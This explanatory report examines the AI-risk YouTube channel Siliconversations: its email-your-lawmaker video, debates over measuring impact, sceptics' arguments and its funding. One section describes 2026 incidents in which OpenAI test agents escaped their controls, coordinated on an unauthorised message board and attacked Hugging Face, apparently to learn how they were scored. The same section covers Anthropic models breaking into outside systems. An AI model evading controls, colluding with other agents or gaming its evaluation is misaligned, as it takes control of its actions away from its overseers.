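# Siliconversations: a comic YouTube channel on AI risk

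## What Siliconversations is and what it argues

Siliconversations is a comic YouTube channel that explains the dangers of advanced AI with stick-figure drawings. AISafety.com, a directory for people who want to follow efforts to prevent those dangers, describes the channel in its list *Media channels* (2026) as "Entertaining stick figure explainers on (mostly) AI safety" and gives its subjects as alignment, corporate negligence, regulation and effects on society. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days*, a September 2025 survey of video makers, lists the channel under "Longform" and notes that it has received money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled advanced AI.

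The channel appears to be one man's work, judging by how Michaël Trazzi (2025), who also makes AI safety videos, writes about it in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*. Neither Trazzi nor the two lists give the man's name or background, or say when he started or how long his videos usually are.

Trazzi describes the channel as "relatively unknown" at the end of May 2025. By September, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently, put the views on its AI safety videos at about 2 million. The comment was on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), a post by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen. The figure is one reader's round number with no breakdown by video, so the views could have come from a steady audience or a couple of hits. Other channels were reaching far more people. A single video that Rational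 Animations made with ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, had 1.4 million views by September. AI in Context, the channel of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, later passed 10 million with one video.

80,000 Hours, which also makes videos about AI risk, thanked Siliconversations in the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced its video on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. The post did not say what the thanks were for. AISafety.com still listed the channel on 11 March 2026. In an undated post, corbin, a hostile user of the forum awful.systems, discussed a video in which the channel answered a critic. It is unclear from these sources whether the channel was still posting at the end of 2026.

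### The ideas behind the videos

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The script of the Rational Animations video, published as *RA x ControlAI video*, gives a more practical test, which is whether the AI could do whatever a human could do on a computer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task.

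Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It is a separate problem from making the system capable, since a capable system can be good at pursuing the wrong goal. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans.

ControlAI combines these ideas to argue that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to contain or control it. ControlAI concludes that countries must coordinate to stop anyone from building such AI, because human extinction could follow. The group defines "superintelligent" AI as more powerful than any person, company or nation, so someone could accept that machines will outthink people at nearly everything and still doubt that they would overpower a state. The timing is also disputed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on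 humanity* (2026), most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger.

It is reasonably clear that Siliconversations makes two of the claims in this argument: that AGI is possible and that AI could kill people. The critic's video, corbin reports, named the channel among several that make the first claim, and the channel put the second in a title. The hard part is getting from the first claim to the second, which is where alignment would have to come in. AISafety.com confirms that the channel covers alignment but doesn't outline its reasoning. The terms "corporate negligence" and "regulations" suggest videos about particular companies and laws, but the entry names none, so it doesn't help us judge how accurately the channel reports the news.

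### The 17-second video

The video that others describe in most detail is *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, released on 30 May 2025. It covers emailing elected representatives about the risks of AI, using a tool that ControlAI built for the purpose.

The title is a good joke and also contains most of the argument. It imitates clickbait that offers a quick fix for belly fat or a slow laptop, but here the problem is death by AI and the trick is writing to a politician. The joke is funny because the chore is so small compared with the threat, which is also the reason to act: if AI might kill you, and a 17-second email might help prevent it, even a small chance of success seems worth the effort.

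That reasoning works only if emails can persuade lawmakers and lawmakers can do something about AI. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* makes one version of this case, arguing that most politicians do not know that AI poses an extinction risk and are not working on a ban, so the first job is to tell them.

Trazzi says the entire point of the video was getting viewers to send emails, and calls its maker "relentless" about it. Other channels more often discuss AI risk at length and leave a link for viewers who want to act. By Trazzi's count, viewers sent more than 2,000 emails.

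The template message in ControlAI's *Write to your representative* makes some of the case for worrying. It is meant mainly for people outside the United States and Britain, which have separate tools. (The wording may have changed since May 2025.) The message opens with an appeal to authority, saying that leaders of top AI companies and leading experts are warning of extinction and that the danger comes from superintelligence. It cites as an example the 2023 open statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The statement is a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It shows that prominent people take the risk seriously but gives no argument for why they should.

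The 17-second figure is plausible for sending an email that somebody else wrote, but it is too short to read the text carefully, let alone rewrite it. ControlAI's own estimate for contacting a lawmaker is one to three minutes. That estimate also covers letters and phone calls, which are slower than email, so the two figures may not conflict.

The channel's clearest policy request is that viewers tell their representatives they are concerned about AI. It sends viewers to a tool from ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. This helps ControlAI's campaign whether or not the channel's maker supports a ban. But Trazzi describes the request only as emailing representatives "about risks from AI", which does not necessarily imply support for ControlAI's whole programme.

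## Whether its videos lead viewers to act

Michaël Trazzi makes the fullest case for Siliconversations in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, where he argues that a funder who wants videos to make people act should rank the channel first. His evidence is the 17-second video, which he says produced at least 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

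Trazzi first made the argument in a comment under the post by Abramovitch and Chen, who had ranked AI safety channels by cost-effectiveness and left Siliconversations out. He had started a spreadsheet to compare creators, partly because of this channel. He also thought the pair had scored his own videos badly, so he had a reason to want a different measure. But his measure ranks somebody else's channel first, which makes his praise easier to believe. Nearly all the detailed praise on record comes from him.

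ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that working with creators had widened its reach. The newspaper gave the 17-second title as an example without naming the channel; Trazzi attributes the video to Siliconversations. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, about a tenth of Trazzi's figure for this one video.

### Testing the 2.5% figure

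Dividing 2,000 emails by 80,000 views gives 2.5%. The share of viewers who wrote to a politician is probably lower, because one person can send several emails.

ControlAI's totals give a rough idea of how many people wrote. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, by the group's chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), counts more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people between December 2024 and January 2026, or about five each. At that rate, about 375 people sent the video's 2,000 emails, equal to just under 0.5% of views. This is likely an underestimate, since the totals include supporters who wrote repeatedly over many months. If every sender was an American who wrote once to both senators and a representative, making three emails each, about 670 people wrote, or 0.8% of views.

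Other errors would instead make the share of viewers who acted look too low. Some people will have watched twice, so there were fewer viewers than views. A count based on the online tool would also miss anyone who sent ControlAI's template message by hand. Between 0.5% and 1% of viewers seems a reasonable guess, with a lot of room for error.

That would still be a good result. If the count is roughly right, several hundred people acted because of a video, whereas one commenter under Abramovitch and Chen's post thought that basically nobody does, even after a good half-hour one.

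*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, reports that about 2% of ControlAI's subscribers act when it emails them asking them to contact lawmakers. Those people had already signed up to hear from a campaign, whereas many of the video's viewers presumably came for the jokes, so even 0.5% of viewers acting looks respectable. But ControlAI has 180,000 subscribers, so at that 2% rate one mailing would lead 3,600 people to act, several times as many as the video probably did.

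Some viewers may also have joined the mailing list after sending their first email, in which case their later messages would appear in ControlAI's total but not in Trazzi's 2,000.

The harder problem is that there was no control group. ControlAI's 160,000 messages average about 375 a day, so the 2,000 credited to the video equal five or six days of average traffic. Traffic in May 2025 may have been much lower than that, in which case the video would account for nearly all of the 2,000. Daily counts from the weeks before and after the release would mostly settle this, but Trazzi doesn't give them or explain how anyone linked the emails to the video. The count most likely came from ControlAI, which runs the tool and benefits if creators believe that such videos work. The attribution to this video is more likely to be badly wrong than the number of messages.

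The video's emails make up about 1% of the campaign's messages, which ControlAI now puts at more than 195,000. The group counts 14 videos made with creators. If each had led to 2,000 emails, together they would account for about a seventh of the total. Unless one of the others did far better, most messages came by some other route, such as advertising or the mailing list.

It is also unclear how much the emails achieved. If senders were spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives and the 650 British constituencies, each lawmaker would have received about two. Two emails are easy to ignore, though they might stand out if nobody had raised the subject with that office before. ControlAI says that more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign in part because constituents sent them thousands of messages. But its staff also brief lawmakers in person, and about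 half of the British lawmakers they brief go on to support the campaign, so the meetings alone could explain most of that support.

### The comparison with Rational Animations

Four weeks before the 17-second video, ControlAI had worked with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, on *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025). That video got 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many as the 17-second video. Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it led to many fewer emails. He gives no number, but if there were fewer than 2,000, the rate was below 0.14 emails per hundred views, compared with at least 2.5 for Siliconversations.

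He attributes this to the 17-second video containing only the request. The script of the *RA x ControlAI video* fits this explanation well. Almost all of it is an argument that leads from today's chatbots to superintelligence. Only the closing lines contain a request, which is to visit ControlAI's website and join the movement, with no mention of writing to a lawmaker. To send an email, a viewer had to go to the site, find the tool and decide to use it.

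This supports Trazzi's explanation but makes the comparison less fair, because the two videos had different calls to action. Rational Animations might have come out ahead on website visits or new subscribers. Trazzi acknowledged in his original comment that its much larger audience could lead to a lot of useful work later that is hard to measure.

The audiences probably differed too. A small channel draws more of its views from regulars who like and trust the person making the videos. When YouTube recommends a video to a million strangers, a smaller share of them will do what it asks. So part of the gap may come from who was watching rather than from how strongly the video urged them to act. A single channel could test this by making two similar videos, one built around the request and one with the request at the end. Trazzi suggests that 80,000 Hours and ControlAI could report how much their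 traffic rose after each creator's video, which would take less work.

Building a video around one request has a drawback. When Rational Animations published its script on the forum LessWrong, a commenter wished that it had not tied itself to a single organisation. He worried that viewers would follow the link, come to trust ControlAI's other material, and feel used if that material turned out to be misleading. This worry applies more strongly to a video that is entirely about using ControlAI's tool. General advice on what to do about AI risk would stay useful for longer, but if Trazzi is right, it would also produce fewer emails.

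### Scoring the channel in viewer-minutes

Abramovitch and Chen wanted a measure that would let donors compare AI safety projects in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. For video they began with the viewer-minute, which is one minute of video watched by one person, and weighted it for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

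Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or relevant talent counts for more. Qf is fidelity, or how well an important message gets across compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade. A video gets 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of Miles's. Qm is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from 1 for the message they most want people to hear to −1 for its opposite.

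Finally, they divided by cost, including the value of the creator's unpaid time and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors. They assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video when creators sent no data. Good channels scored 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, compared with an estimated score of about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement.

They do not seem to have scored Siliconversations. They added Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* to their unweighted table after readers suggested additions, but neither the post nor the discussion under it gives a figure for this channel.

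Applying the formula to the 17-second video requires making up several inputs. The table shows quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar for 80,000 views, assuming that viewers watched 33% of the video. It uses a Qa of 4, the same as the pair gave Rational Animations, and a Qf of 0.5, near the top of what they gave anyone except Miles. Qm is also 0.5, for a funder who likes emails to lawmakers half as much as their favourite message. These three weights multiply to 1, so they don't affect the result. The lengths and costs are guesses.

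| Assumed cost | 5 minutes long | 10 minutes long | 15 minutes long |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 132 | 264 | 396 |
| $2,000 | 66 | 132 | 198 |
| $5,000 | 26 | 53 | 79 |

So the video could be among the best on the list or about level with a Super Bowl advertisement. Advertising income makes the score even less stable. One YouTuber in the discussion estimated that longer videos earn $3 to $10 per thousand views, which would be $240 to $800 here. If the video cost $1,000 to make, $800 of income would multiply its score by five. The score grows without limit as the net cost approaches zero, and Abramovitch and Chen accept that a podcast with large revenues "somewhat breaks" their formulas.

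This calculation does not include the emails viewers sent to lawmakers, so every number in the table would be the same if they had sent none.

### The dispute over watch time

Several readers raised versions of this objection. One compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a malaria charity hands out instead of the cases it prevents. Another, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds. He thought the post had really measured cost per view.

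In reply to similar criticism, Abramovitch wrote that viewer-minutes are an imperfect proxy for engagement, and that a funder is really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. Trazzi built his case for Siliconversations on that reply, arguing that if letters to the government are the goal, it makes sense to count them.

Abramovitch could answer that his Qa scores already reflect some evidence about action. He gave Miles's audience a Qa of 12, partly because three people told him that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. By the same logic, 2,000 emails would be a reason to give Siliconversations a higher Qa than the 4 assumed above. But setting Qa this way relies heavily on the evaluator's judgement and favours channels whose fans the evaluator happens to meet.

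Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the drop was mild, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long. He said he would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes. The smaller audience would watch for 300 to 360 million minutes in total and the larger one for 200 million, so he does discount long videos a little.

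The ranking depends heavily on the unit. When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 and AI in Context second with 36, while Rational Animations got 5. Assuming it cost $2,000, the 17-second video would rank second, with 40.

Trazzi's replacement formula removes length and watch time. It multiplies views by the same three weights and by successful calls to action per view. Views multiplied by actions per view equals the number of actions, so his "quality-adjusted views" are a weighted count of actions. For the 17-second video, with weights that multiply to 1, the result is 2,000.

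This is simpler and closer to what Abramovitch said he wanted, but a video that convinces a million people and asks them for nothing scores zero. The formula also counts a 17-second email the same as a change of career unless someone adds a weight for the type of action. Trazzi concedes that counting actions alone might be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. He would rather compare creators who do the same job, whether that is introducing people to the subject, getting them to act or informing those who already work on it. He puts Siliconversations in the group that gets people to act.

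Chen defended the original exercise on the grounds that imperfect public estimates are better than none and that others can correct them. Abramovitch did not want the post to cause large shifts in funding.

Surveys can measure whether a video changed anyone's mind, which neither formula can do. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, wrote in the same discussion that his group surveys people who have seen its media work, including some YouTube videos. On average, 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still thought so later. A similar survey of people who watched a Siliconversations video, with a comparison group who watched something else, would show whether the video changes people's minds in addition to getting them to send emails.

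## What sceptics say about its claims and its funding

Sceptics noticed Siliconversations through a video mostly about three popular science channels, Kyle Hill, SciShow and Kurzgesagt. *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI* attacks their episodes on AI risk. Its description doesn't name its maker, who has worked in software since the 1980s, but he is probably Carl Brown of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. The description faults SciShow for leaving out the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) credits Brown with pointing to the same document. The latest news stories in the source list are from late November 2025, so the video probably came out around the end of that year.

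The critic calls the ideas he opposes "L.I.E.S.", although the description explains only three of the letters. Lethality is the idea that AI could cause extinction, which he calls "unsupported nonsense". Inevitability is the belief that nobody can stop or regulate AI. Exceptionalism is the belief that AI is unlike earlier technologies, and in discussing it he rejects a comparison with nuclear power. His sources date the discovery of fission to 1939 and the atomic bombings to 1945, and also cover the first neural networks. He seems to argue that nuclear physics went from discovery to weapon in under seven years, while AI has taken decades.

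The charge of inevitability doesn't fit Siliconversations well. The channel asks viewers to email lawmakers, so its creator presumably thinks lawmakers can do something. According to corbin, the critic mentioned the channel only briefly, for saying that AGI is possible.

The channel replied with its own video. corbin, who had posted the critic's video to awful.systems with approval, thought the reply was so bad that they spent a few minutes looking into the channel's backers. corbin didn't explain in the comment what the channel argued or what was bad about the reply. The comment is one anonymous person's opinion and doesn't help much in judging who made the better case.

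It does contain one useful detail: the channel's answer flattered ControlAI, which the critic had criticised by name. ControlAI had worked with the channel on the 17-second video, so the channel was defending a partner. The defence could still be right, but viewers would need to know about the partnership to weigh it, and corbin doesn't mention whether the channel disclosed it in the video.

### Whether AGI and loss of control are realistic

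The critic's evidence against AGI mostly counts against only one way of building it. He cites Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of current methods, and an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, under a heading about how more computers won't lead to AGI. Both could be right about that and AGI could still be possible by another route. Sutskever evidently thinks it is, because he left OpenAI to start a company that aims to build superintelligence. The Red Lines document, which the critic prefers to the better-known statement on extinction, warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". Two of the critic's own sources, Sutskever and the Red Lines document, are therefore closer to Siliconversations than to him on the one claim he is known to have attributed to the channel.

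Loss of control is a harder claim to defend. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most experts see no scientific support for imminent danger to the whole species. The reasons it gave were that doomsday forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. The article cites no survey for what "most experts" think. An expert could also agree with its wording and still expect serious danger in ten years, or a disaster that kills millions of people without wiping out the species.

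Appeals to authority on the other side have a similar weakness. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement that ControlAI's template email cites. But in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, written the same week, he said he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not panicking over. A signature is therefore weaker evidence that the signer thinks AI could cause extinction than a viewer might assume.

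Since April, better evidence than a list of experts has emerged. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* also describes the incident. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

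Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between July and September. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

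These incidents count against the view that existing technology is too weak to worry about. Hundreds of agents cooperated to get round their controls, which is roughly what people who worry about alignment had warned of. But both companies had set their models hacking tasks, so the models were supposed to break into computers, and the failure was that they broke into the wrong ones. A software professional could fairly call Anthropic's configuration mistake an ordinary bug. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which, if true, suggests better engineering can catch at least some of these failures.

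To cause extinction, an AI system would also need a goal that conflicts with human survival, enough power to act on it, and some way to keep people from stopping it. None of the incidents tested all three. Several Anthropic researchers warned in September that rogue AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios. They know the systems well, but their warning is a forecast, and the break-ins alone don't establish that it is correct.

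Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise this gap in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer, and that its predictions of doom cannot be tested. The three work at Mechanize, a start-up trying to automate human work, and they acknowledge that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They therefore have an interest in the answer, but they also expect AI to become very powerful and still reject the prediction of doom. Someone who accepts everything Siliconversations says about AGI could agree with them.

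One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is unreasonable to insist on empirical evidence and rule out every other kind of argument. That seems right about human extinction, which nobody can test by experiment. But smaller claims can be tested, such as whether agents will evade controls to get a better score, and evidence from 2026 has supported them much more than a sceptic would have expected. The further a video goes beyond these claims, the more it depends on reasoning that a short comic format has little room to set out.

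### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Even if the danger is real, talking about it could distract the public from other problems. The critic argues that technology executives would rather have people worry about a science-fiction apocalypse than about disinformation, unemployment and human rights. His sources include lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged suicide, reports of police surveillance in New York, and a news story on nearly 50,000 job cuts for which employers cited AI.

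The editors of the journal *Nature* have made a similar complaint, calling narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asking for serious discussion of actual risks. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* disagrees, arguing that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to put some effort into preventing extinction, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether that effort comes at the expense of people whom AI is already hurting.

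Researchers can test the last point, at least for the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce their worry about immediate harms.

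This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, because the researchers fixed their plans in advance and used a large sample. However, reading a headline is much less exposure than watching a whole video, and regular viewers of Siliconversations watch many. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, supports the same conclusion as the experiments. It found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, which would be surprising if years of extinction talk had pushed other worries aside.

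Lawmakers are different because they have limited time and staff, and an afternoon that a senator spends on extinction can't be spent on facial recognition. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, gave an example in May 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had held a panel on the existential threat of AI, and Hanna was disappointed to see him going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space".

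Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer about another harm. She thinks funding for the opposing camps has polarised the field, so policymakers treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist just when civil rights need more of their attention. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test this, because they measured worries among the public, not policymakers.

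Some evidence suggests that the two causes can help each other. Sanders also joined labour unions and a conservative think tank in endorsing a declaration of AI priorities that included "Accountability for AI companies". FLI promotes the declaration, and many of its new allies do not share its worst fears.

The distraction charge is weaker against Siliconversations than against the movement as a whole, since extinction is only one of the channel's subjects. Most people who sent an email after the 17-second video would probably not have spent that minute writing to Congress about facial recognition. If the emails took time away from other issues, it was the time of the people who had to read them.

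### Who pays and what viewers are told

According to corbin, FLI funded a video that Siliconversations made before its answer to the critic. The amount isn't public. FLI had supported 30 projects by April 2026 through a programme launched the year before, and its application form gives planned spending as $100,000 a month. If FLI spent that much for a full year and split it evenly, each project would have received $40,000. Actual grants could be very different, especially since a project might be one video or a whole series.

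ControlAI's role is less clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes another ControlAI collaboration, which got 1.6 million views, as "paid", but doesn't use that word for the 17-second video. ControlAI also sponsored a SciShow episode that got 1.8 million views. It is reasonable to call ControlAI a partner of Siliconversations, but the newspaper's account doesn't establish that it was a sponsor. ControlAI could have supplied only the emailing tool.

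The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* page requires creators to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". A spoken notice at the start of a video would presumably qualify, and so might a line in the description, which hardly anyone opens. corbin found the channel's backers in a few minutes, which suggests that the funding was not well hidden but doesn't show that ordinary viewers knew about it. There is no record of whether Siliconversations told them in its videos.

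Disclosure would deal with only part of the problem. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) looks for creators who already want to raise awareness of AI risk, especially those who will keep doing so. In September 2026 it prioritised content about the industry's race to replace people, harms and incidents from advanced AI, and ways that humans could lose control of AI. The second topic covers some of what the critic wants discussed. A creator who decided that the danger was exaggerated would have a poor chance of another grant. FLI can therefore influence what YouTube viewers hear by helping creators who agree with it make more videos, without asking anyone to change a script.

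Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes several views of AI seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. SciShow nevertheless ran a sponsored episode called *We've Lost Control of AI*. fromjason.xyz argues that the whole episode was an advertisement, unlike a normal video with a sponsor's message in the middle, and points out that Green left out the word "extinction" when he read the 2023 statement aloud.

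Only some of this applies to Siliconversations. Its 17-second video was built around ControlAI's tool, so it advertised the tool whether or not anyone paid for it. But the video's title, which was about AI killing you, made the subject clear. There is also no sign that the channel's maker doubts what he tells viewers. He mostly covers AI safety, so a grant is more likely to fund extra videos than to change his opinion.

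*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar distinction. It respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though it disagrees with them, and criticises organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. Extinction would be a poor choice for such an organisation because the public ranks it so low, but it may be better for getting clicks. Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos for the channel Species, said that one of his videos flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. Siliconversations would face the same temptation even if it had no funding.

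The most serious accusation is that these videos serve the AI industry. Brown said that ControlAI had approached him about working together, and that after looking into the group he felt it was "acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry". fromjason.xyz agrees, and argues that ControlAI is lobbying for licences that would eliminate freely available models and leave the market to a few companies. Hanna told KQED that hype is driven by the fear of being left behind. Warnings that AI could overpower humanity might feed that fear, since they make the product sound extraordinary.

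The theory has some basis. Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who worries about AI himself, thinks many people in the movement risk getting too close to the companies. But fromjason.xyz acknowledges that it couldn't establish who funds ControlAI, and ControlAI's main demand is a ban on superintelligence, which several of these companies are trying to build. Licences might protect them from competitors, but a ban would stop them from building what they hope to sell. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI have also been attacking the movement as "doomers" who hold back American progress, which would be odd if the movement were producing propaganda for those companies.
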